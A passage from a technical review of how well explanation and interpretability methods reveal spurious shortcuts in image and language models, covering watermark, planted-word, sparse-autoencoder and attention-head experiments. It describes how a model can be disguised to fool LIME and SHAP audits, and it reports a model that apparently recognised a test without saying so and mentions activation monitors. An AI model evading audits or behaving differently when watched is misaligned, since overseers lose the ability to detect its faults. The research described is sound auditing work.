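Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About a quarter of the participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter were unfamiliar with machine learning. The researchers warned a random half of the participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answers.

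| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only predictions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation vectors | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had both a warning and concept activation vectors tended to reject the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is effective without a warning. That is right if the aim is to keep a faulty model out of a hospital, since a median rating of 3 would not be enough to keep it out. But even without a warning, SmoothGrad and concept activation vectors lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, so they made participants less confident in the faulty model without convincing them that it was faulty. Participants who saw only predictions rated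 the two models equally.

### Watermarks that mean something and watermarks that don't

The false alarms in these results raise the more basic question of whether a heatmap reflects the model or just the picture. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (*Feature salience*, 2026) tested this with a translucent watermark like the one in the horse pictures. They trained small image networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of a dataset with 4,800 pictures of each animal. In the first, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it was on half of each, so it carried no information about the animal. In the third, no training picture had it.

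The measure of performance was AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Guessing gives 0.5, and using the watermark alone would give 0.8 on the first version of the data. Networks trained on that version scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. These networks had clearly learned to use the watermark, though they also used the animals. Networks trained on the second version scored about 0.89 on all three kinds of test data.

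Clark and colleagues then added the watermark to every test picture and calculated five kinds of attribution with and without it. They divided the average size of the attributions inside the watermark by the average over the whole picture:

$$\text{RIW} = \frac{\text{average of } |A_i| \text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{average of } |A_i| \text{ over all pixels}}$$

A value of 2 means that the watermark's pixels received twice the average importance. Without a watermark, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.25. These are the values for watermarked pictures of cats:

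| Method | Watermark linked to dogs | Equally common on both | Never seen in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, first variant | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, second variant | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |

All five methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, and most strongly in networks trained without watermarks. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no network, scored 1.79. Across all the networks, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the importance given to that area, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or meaningless in training explained only 2% or 3%. Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly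 follow *salience*, or how much part of a picture stands out.

They then reversed the coding of brightness, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks were about as accurate as before. But Gradient SHAP and the first variant of relevance propagation now gave the watermark less importance than they gave the same area in pictures without it. Integrated gradients did the same for the networks trained on data that included watermarks.

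The formulas suggest why. Integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the difference between the pixel's value and a baseline value, usually zero. With a baseline of zero, a pixel coded as 0.9 gets nine times the multiplier of one coded as 0.1, even if the slopes are equal. Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel's value, and it kept highlighting the watermark.

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and changed the lightness of whole pictures. When half the animals were darker than usual and half the vehicles lighter, the networks learned to use lightness. Their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness was no longer linked to the class. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright test pictures and less in dark ones, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave altered lightness extra importance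 only in the networks that had learned the shortcut, which is what a user would want.

### Replies to the watermark experiment

An explanation that highlights a meaningless watermark can be correct, because a model can rely on a feature that carries no information about the label. Suppose one input is the true signal plus some noise, $x_1 = s + n$, and another is the noise alone, $x_2 = n$. The best model computes $x_1 - x_2 = s$. Changing $x_2$ changes the output, even though $x_2$ predicts nothing by itself. Clark and colleagues call such features *suppressors*. A network may use a translucent watermark in the same way, to recover the appearance of the animal underneath.

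Watermarks may also have affected the networks trained without them, whose AUROC was 0.90 on clean pictures but 0.85 when watermarks appeared mainly on dogs. This may partly explain the high importance in the last column of the table. The comparison between the first two columns is stronger evidence, because the networks in the second column performed about equally well with and without watermarks.

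Taking absolute values also weakens the test. Two pixels with attributions of +3 and −3 add 6 to the watermark's importance, although their effects cancel. The watermark's pixels should mostly push towards "dog" in a network that has learned the shortcut, but they may cancel out in one that has learned to ignore the watermark. Adding up the signed attributions might therefore separate the two kinds of network much better. Clark and colleagues took absolute values because they wanted a measure of importance that wasn't tied to one class.

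They also used the methods' default settings and a single type of network. Other researchers have tuned attribution methods to highlight the right parts of a picture, but this requires knowing those parts in advance, and someone looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't. The networks also relied only partly on the watermark. A network that used only the watermark might have produced more distinctive heatmaps, but the results of Adebayo and colleagues offer little support for this, even though their spurious models depended almost completely on the tag.

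Users could also compare the suspect model with a control. The differences between the first two columns are small, but they all have the right sign and are far too consistent over 1,440 test pictures to be chance. The result depends heavily on the control, though. Integrated gradients gave the watermark an importance of 1.89 in the shortcut network, compared with 1.72 in a network trained on balanced data and 2.44 in one trained on clean pictures. The comparison with the clean-picture network would suggest that the shortcut network was the safer of the two. Users can balance the data only if they already know the spurious feature.

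The experiment weakens the evidence from many earlier reports of success, because the shortcuts people notice in heatmaps tend to be features that already stand out in the image. Clark and colleagues mention video games with plain backgrounds and lesions that contrast with the surrounding tissue. In such images, a method that only highlighted edges would seem to explain the model.

This objection doesn't undermine the finding that the classifier relied on the horse watermark, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by editing pictures, a test that doesn't depend on the heatmap being right. Their heatmaps also differed between the classifier that used the watermark and the one that didn't, though they used different variants of relevance propagation for the two. The evidence is now much weaker for shortcuts identified from heatmaps without such edits.

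### Planted words

Tests on text have produced better results, at least for some combinations of model and method. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added invented words to film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one word indicated a positive label and another a negative label. In a harder version, both words appeared and their order determined the label. The altered texts made each dataset 20% larger.

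Two results confirmed that the models had learned the shortcut. Models trained on data with the invented words were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts in which only those words determined the label. The same kinds of model, trained on the original data, were right 50% of the time on these texts, which shows that nothing else in the texts predicts the label.

Bastings and colleagues then ranked the words in each text by attribution. The table gives the share of the shortcut's words that ranked at the top, which means first place for the single word and the first two places for the pair. It covers one set of short film reviews and two models, BERT and an LSTM, which is an older kind of network. LIME hides random subsets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the output.

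| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 95% | 51% | 99% | 100% |
| Gradient, average | 28% | 28% | 41% | 42% |
| Gradient times input | 100% | 92% | 29% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 100% | 83% | 29% | 31% |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of placeholder words | 100% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
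| LIME, 3,000 variations | 100% | 85% | 98% | 77% |

The first two rows use the same gradients. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, so each word has many gradient values, which the user has to reduce to one score. Using the length of the list, treated as a vector, found BERT's shortcut almost every time. Averaging the values found it less than half the time, probably because positive and negative values cancelled. Other researchers had used averages and found single-word shortcuts in only 12% to 13% of cases, and Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to averaging.

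No method was best for both models, and methods that found single-word shortcuts did not always find two-word ones. Gradient times input found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM, but only 35% of the shortcut words in long reviews when one word counted only if another was present. The safest way to choose a method is therefore to plant a shortcut of the suspected kind in the data, train a copy of the model on that data, and see which method finds the shortcut.

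These percentages measure how often a method finds a shortcut that exists, but not how often it raises a false alarm, because the researchers didn't compare the results with attributions from models that ignored the invented words. This gap is important because an invented word might stand out in a text much as the watermark did in the earlier experiment's pictures. But salience can't fully explain the results, because the same method found the invented words in one model and missed them in the other.

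### Shortcuts of varying strength

The invented words always predicted the label, while most real shortcuts predict it less reliably. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews to measure how strong a shortcut has to be before a model uses it. They made one actor appear only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones, then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify the reviews as positive or negative.

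With the names planted in 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 75 of them, swapping in the "negative" actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84% to 54%, and swapping in the "positive" actor lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. At 1%, the model misclassified every review with the wrong actor. Even when each name appeared in only 0.1% of reviews, and a fifth of those had the opposite label, the wrong name lowered accuracy by about 4 points. Tests with perfect shortcuts therefore leave out many weaker ones that still do harm.

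In *Hide and Seek* (October 2026), Tokas, Nair and colleagues tested whether explanations track a shortcut as it grows stronger. They added a coloured block, with a different colour for each class, to a share of the training pictures, and trained a separate classifier at each of 11 shares from 0% to 100%. The more pictures had the block, the more the classifiers relied on it and the worse they did without it. If explanations track this reliance, attributions to real features, such as hair or glasses, should shrink as it grows.

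The table gives the correlation between each method's average attribution to such features and the accuracy gap between clean pictures and pictures with the block. A method that tracks this gap correctly should have a correlation near 1.

| Method | Celebrity photographs | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Concept activation vectors | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Substitute model, ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
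| Substitute model, CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Substitute model, SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

The last three methods train a simpler model on named concepts to imitate the classifier, then read off the simpler model's weights. They differ in which network recognises the concepts. Their correlations were sometimes strong, but none of the three methods gave correlations with the right sign on both datasets.

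Hide and Seek, Tokas and colleagues' own method, uses a vision-language model to find a concept in a picture, covers that region, and measures how much the classifier's output changes. This automates the kind of edit used in behavioural tests, which may explain the method's success. An earlier comparison in the same work favoured Hide and Seek because the correct answers also came from covering regions, so Tokas and colleagues added the coloured blocks.

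The experiment doesn't show whether any of these methods would have found the block, because the block was not among the concepts they tested. They could show only that the classifier relied less on the concepts they did test. Someone with a single classifier couldn't see even that, because they would have no series of 11 to compare it with. Hide and Seek also can't test a concept without a location, such as the lighting of a scene, so it would miss a shortcut like the overall lightness in Clark and colleagues' second experiment.

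### Models built to hide what they rely on

The models discussed so far were not designed to hide their shortcuts, but a company seeking approval for a discriminatory model would have reason to design one that does. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that such a company could exploit the way some explanation methods work. LIME and the related method SHAP need no access to a model's internals. They alter an input in many ways, observe how the output changes, and estimate each feature's contribution from those changes. SHAP weights the results using a formula from game theory.

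Many of the altered inputs are unrealistic. LIME adds random noise to every value in a table, which could turn two previous arrests into 2.7. Hooker and Mentch's example of pregnant men arose by accident from the same problem, but a developer can exploit it deliberately. If a program can tell artificial inputs from real ones, a model can use a forbidden feature for real people and a permitted one for the explanation's queries. The explanation then correctly describes the model's behaviour on the queries but doesn't reveal that the model uses the forbidden feature for real people.

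Slack and colleagues tested this disguise on records of 6,172 criminal defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. The underlying models used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. The researchers report that, with the disguise in place, neither LIME nor SHAP flagged the sensitive feature as important for any test case.

Most replies try to make the queries more realistic. *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling* (2020) changed how LIME chooses its variations and detected the hidden bias more accurately than standard LIME. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists several other methods. One draws its variations from near the input, another uses programs that generate plausible data, and a third fills in missing values while preserving the relations between features. Researchers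 have also compared ordinary explanations with ones restricted to realistic inputs, since a large difference between the two suggests that the model has been disguised. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the defendant experiment with combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which were better at exposing the bias.

A developer who knows the auditor's method could also try to recognise its queries, so these defences depend on how closely the queries resemble real data. An auditor can avoid the problem by using real records. On these, the disguised model still classed every African American defendant as high-risk and everyone else as low-risk, because its developer needed it to discriminate against real people. Comparing its decisions by race would have revealed the discrimination without any explanation method. To detect subtler discrimination, the auditor could change only the race in real records and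 see whether the decision changes, since most of the edited records would still look like those of real people.

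## Looking for spurious features inside the network

A disguised model can fool LIME and SHAP because they use only its inputs and outputs. Someone with access to the network itself can also examine its *activations*, the numbers that each layer computes and passes to the next. They can split the activations into units, work out what each responds to, and switch units off to see whether the decision changes. Switching off a unit is like making a counterfactual edit inside the network instead of in the input.

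Single numbers in a layer, called neurons, are often hard to interpret because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a weighted sum of directions $v_i$ from a large dictionary:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activity of unit $i$, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon(x)$ is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training penalises both this error and the total activity, so only a few units are active for any one input. Researchers hope that each unit has one meaning.

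Suppose a classifier computes a score by adding two activations with weights 0.5 and 1, and labels a biography "nurse" if the score is above 1. For one biography, the activations are (2.2, 1.6), so the score is 2.7. The autoencoder splits these activations into a unit for hospitals, with activity 1 and direction (1, 0), and a unit for female pronouns, with activity 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8). Without the pronoun unit, the activations are (1, 0), the score falls to 0.5 and the label changes, so this decision relied on the pronouns.

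Switching off thousands of units one at a time is slow, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, estimated the effect on an output measure $m$ from its slope:

$$m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x) \;\approx\; -f_i\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}$$

The right-hand side is the negative of gradient times input, computed for internal units instead of pixels or words. For the pronoun unit, it gives $-2 \times 1.1 = -2.2$, which is exact because the invented classifier is linear. In a real network the estimate can be wrong, particularly in the early layers. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the actual activity, as in integrated gradients.

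### Gender in a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues tested the approach on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses by their professional biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Many methods for correcting a shortcut need some examples in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label, and the training data had none. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

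The classifier was a linear model that used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The researchers used the slope estimates to identify 67 autoencoder units with a substantial effect on the classifier's decisions. To interpret each unit, they read the passages that activated it most in a large general text collection and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the units irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and switched off all 55. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biased data with those units still off.

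In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, with "professor" counted as male and "nurse" as female. It should be close to 50% if the classifier ignores gender.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 units removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
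| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 units removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the four groups are equally large, we can use the first two columns to work out the accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and on those who don't. The classifier's answer matches both profession and gender or neither for male professors and female nurses, and exactly one of the two for female professors and male nurses. The original classifier must therefore have been right about 99% of the time on people who fit the pattern and 24.5% on the rest. Removing the 55 units changed these figures to about 92.5% and 84.5%. The removal lowered accuracy on the biographies the classifier was trained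 on, as we would expect if gender had been helping it there.

Concept bottleneck probing, which also needs no balanced data, trains a classifier on how closely the activations match a list of named concepts. It did worse than removing units chosen by hand. Choosing units by hand also worked at least as well as choosing 55 units using gender labels from the balanced set. Removing neurons worked much less well, even with those labels. Marks and colleagues had planned to judge neurons by hand too, but gave up because they could interpret essentially none of them.

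This is strong evidence that the units mattered to the classifier, because the final test used biographies in which gender no longer predicted profession. It is weaker evidence that the method would reveal a shortcut nobody expected, because the researchers had built the gender shortcut into the data themselves and most people would recognise a unit for female pronouns. A unit for camera settings or a hospital's staining might look meaningless or relevant to the task.

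A shortcut could also be in the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce. This error made up 1% to 15% of the variance in Pythia-70M. Discarding the error in the model's main stream of activations severely disrupted its performance at choosing singular or plural verbs. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) mapped the biography classifier again, once with a general autoencoder and once with one fine-tuned for a specialised domain. Both maps still included error terms that affected the decision.

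The verb experiment also shows that the number of units that matter to a decision depends partly on how the researcher divides the activations. Fewer than 100 autoencoder units and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. The comparison favors the autoencoder, because a single error term can contain a lot of information. Still, the count reflects the choice of units as well as the model, and it is little help in estimating how many words an attacker would have to change.

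### Attention heads that carry a shortcut

Researchers can also examine the parts a network already has, such as a language model's *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier words to the word the model is processing. The previous section described how Eshuijs and colleagues used actors' names as shortcuts of varying strength. They also traced how those names influenced GPT-2's decision.

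Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a positive review with the "negative" actor's name, then on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender. Next, they repeated the first run but replaced the activity of one component with its activity from the second. If the replacement changed the answer, that component carried information about the name. They measured the change using the difference between the model's scores for the two labels.

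Three attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect: head 2 in layer 11, followed by heads 10 and 6 in layer 10. The strongest head attended more to the shortcut name than to a random name and pushed the answer further towards a label. The heads depended on earlier processing, particularly in the first layer, that seems to look up information about the name. This suggests that the model converts the name into evidence for a label before it has processed the whole review.

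To test this explanation, the researchers gave the model random names but inserted the activity that the "negative" actor's name would have caused along this route. Accuracy on positive reviews fell by 11.0 points, compared with 19.5 when the actor's name was present. The route therefore explains a little over half of the effect.

Disabling the heads removed much of the shortcut with little effect on ordinary reviews. The figures before the change are calculated from the published differences.

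| Review | Actor's name | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Original | 82.5% | 82.2% |
| Positive | "Negative" actor | 62.9% | 81.4% |
| Negative | Original | 72.5% | 73.1% |
| Negative | "Positive" actor | 31.6% | 61.8% |

With the heads disabled, the wrong actor lowered accuracy by 6 points on average, down from 30. Nearly all of the remaining loss came from the "positive" actor, who still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points. Eshuijs and colleagues had identified the heads mainly by using the "negative" actor, so other heads may transmit more of the "positive" actor's influence. They also warn that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

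Tracing the heads required knowing the shortcut, because someone had to choose which name to replace. To look for unknown shortcuts, Eshuijs and colleagues turned the finding into an attribution method. It selects the heads that push hardest towards a label and gives input word $i$ the score

$$\sum_{h} A_{h,i}\; \text{LD}(x_i W_h)$$

where $A_{h,i}$ is how much attention head $h$ pays to the word, $W_h$ converts the word's activations $x_i$ into what the head would pass on, and LD is the resulting difference between the two labels' scores. The method separated shortcut names from random names about as well as LIME and better than integrated gradients, and it needed one run of the model where LIME needed 3,000. On reviews without planted names, it was also better than both at finding ratings such as "4/10", a known shortcut in this dataset.

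The scores can still mislead, because by the later layers a word's activations contain information from the words before it. If a model processes a whole sentence properly and stores the result at the full stop, the method may highlight the full stop. The experiment also covers only one model and one kind of shortcut.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues examined whether sparse autoencoders add anything to what simpler methods can do. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect concepts from a language model's activations. Some probes used autoencoder units and others used the activations directly. The tests covered conditions in which interpretable units might be expected to help: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data.

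Autoencoder probes sometimes outperformed ordinary probes on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary probes gave no consistent improvement. The autoencoder units helped reveal spurious correlations and faulty labels in datasets, because a person could read what a successful probe was using. However, the researchers got similar results from simple methods without an autoencoder. These tests measured how well the units detect a concept, not how well a person can edit a model with them, so they don't contradict the biography experiment. But they weaken the case for training a compute-intensive autoencoder just to find faults in a dataset.

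Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, compared trained autoencoders with partly random versions. In one version, each unit's direction started at random and had to stay close to its starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). If the usual tests measured whether an autoencoder had found meaningful features, this version should have done much worse.

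| Test | Trained | Kept near random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Predicting from a description when a unit is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with units | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the second test, a language model wrote a description of a unit, and another model used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the unit. Half of the passages activated it, so guessing would give 0.5. In the last test, the researchers replaced some of the activity for "Paris" with activity for another city, such as Tokyo. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

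Training could still have turned each "near random" unit a long way towards something useful. The activations here have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in such a space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting point, which is far above chance.

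Fully random versions did worse on most tests. With fixed random directions, the autoencoder reproduced only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a trained one. When the researchers instead fixed at random which inputs activate each unit, only about 30% of the units had description scores above 0.7. The exception was concept detection, where fixed random directions and trained ones both scored 0.70 in one comparison.

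Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on sparse autoencoders. The criticism implies that a good description score is poor evidence that a unit is a feature the network uses. They did not test removing a spurious feature from a classifier. Repeating the biography experiment with random units would show whether its success depended on the learned units.

Their experiment on artificial data gives more reason to worry that autoencoders miss rare shortcuts. They created activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder to recover them. When some features were much more common than others, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. Gender appears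 in nearly every biography, so an autoencoder has many chances to learn it. But an autoencoder trained on general text might have no unit for an actor's name, even though a name in 0.3% of reviews was enough to mislead GPT-2 badly.

### Chance matches and ambiguous units

Large dictionaries also produce false discoveries. The autoencoders in the main comparison had 73,728 units. If none of them were related to gender, a test at the usual 5% significance level would flag about 3,700. Testing those again on fresh examples would leave about 184, and a third round about nine. Alternatively, the researcher could flag a unit only if the probability of its result arising by chance was less than about one in 1.5 million.

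A unit can keep passing the test on fresh examples even if the network never uses it. A concept affects many of the activations at once, so even a unit with a random direction can contain real information about it. Korznikov and colleagues point out that, with tens of thousands of units, some will correlate with almost any concept. Switching units off is therefore a necessary second check, because it tests whether the network uses them.

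*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists three problems with switching off a unit. An intervention may affect several behaviours, it may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several units may seem to control the same behaviour. The paper also describes a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for male doctors could represent either "doctor" or "male", and no example from that text distinguishes the two. The model is biased if the neuron represents "doctor" and makes it choose the masculine form, but if the neuron represents "male", the model may just be expressing a gender stated in the source text.

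The biography classifier's training data had the same ambiguity, since every professor was male. Marks and colleagues avoided it by interpreting the units with general text, where men have many professions. But a unit may respond to different things in different kinds of text. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used chat conversations to identify a unit for refusing requests, but the unit failed to generalise to web pages. Researchers therefore need to check a label based on general text on the kind of input the model will receive in use.

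### From an internal finding to an attack

An attacker usually can't switch off units inside someone else's model. To exploit an internal finding, they have to find an input that activates the relevant unit and still serves their purpose. Changing the input also lets an auditor test a unit's label. If the label implies that a certain change will cause a certain mistake, the auditor can make the change and check whether the model makes that mistake.

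In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, first released in 2021, Casper and colleagues looked for spurious features in image classifiers. They used an image generator to create conspicuous patches that made a network give a chosen wrong label. Because the patches showed recognisable things, they suggested which features the network associated with that label. They then tested the suspected association by pasting a natural picture of the feature into a photograph of something else. If the network gave the associated label, the association was real and anyone with a suitable picture could exploit it. Lapuschkin and colleagues ran a similar test when they put the horse watermark on a sports car.

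A pasted picture also covers part of the scene, which alone can cause a mistake. A good test therefore compares it with unrelated pictures of the same size in the same place, and counts only changes to the predicted label. It should also use photographs that played no part in finding the association. A researcher who tries hundreds of patches and reports the best one has the same problem as someone who searches thousands of units.

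In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and colleagues later tested how well such tools help people find a fault they don't already know about. They planted 12 triggers of three kinds in an image network: small patches, changes of style, and natural objects. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong label. Even when given pictures that contained the trigger, the 16 attribution methods they tried often failed to highlight it, which agrees with the planted-signal tests in the previous section.

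The study also tested seven methods that generate pictures from the network itself, and people tried to identify the planted triggers from those pictures. These methods don't need examples of the trigger, so the test is closer to a real audit, where nobody has an example to start with. But planted triggers may be easier to find than natural shortcuts, because the network learned to link each one strongly to a single label.

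Predicting a shortcut from a network's internals and confirming it on new inputs gives much stronger evidence than finding a plausible label for a unit. The prediction can fail, but a person can nearly always find a description that fits a unit's most active examples. The biography classifier's units for female-associated language lead us to predict that it will misclassify female professors as nurses. Tests on the balanced set confirmed this, and the error rate there also shows how much the shortcut hurts accuracy.

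### Turning activations into text

In 2026, some researchers began to replace dictionaries of units with written descriptions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of a set of activations, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. A person can read the description directly, without first labeling thousands of units.

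The descriptions could mention a user's gender or occupation when it could be inferred from the context. This helps someone looking for spurious features, but a model can represent gender without basing its decision on it, as networks trained on balanced celebrity photographs did.

Training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable. In principle, the two copies could settle on wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their case studies with other methods. They also used the technique at Anthropic to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. In a separate benchmark, AI agents were better at investigating a deliberately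 misaligned model with the tool than without it, and they could succeed without the model's training data.

Another approach reads concepts from a model's middle layers with a single matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that sorts activations into clusters and mostly discards those that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. They present this as preliminary work.

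These tools are part of a wider change in aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks towards solving practical problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, from mainly trying to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

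One reason for the shift to looking inside the network is that a model's written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also need to know what a model was responding to when it misbehaved, which is close to knowing which features it relied on.

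Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because reading a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Written descriptions of activations still need checking by other methods, so for spurious features they may be most useful at present for suggesting what to test. If a description mentions a hospital's marker when a model reads an X-ray, an auditor can remove the marker and see whether the diagnosis changes. The model may still rely on the marker even if the description doesn't mention it.
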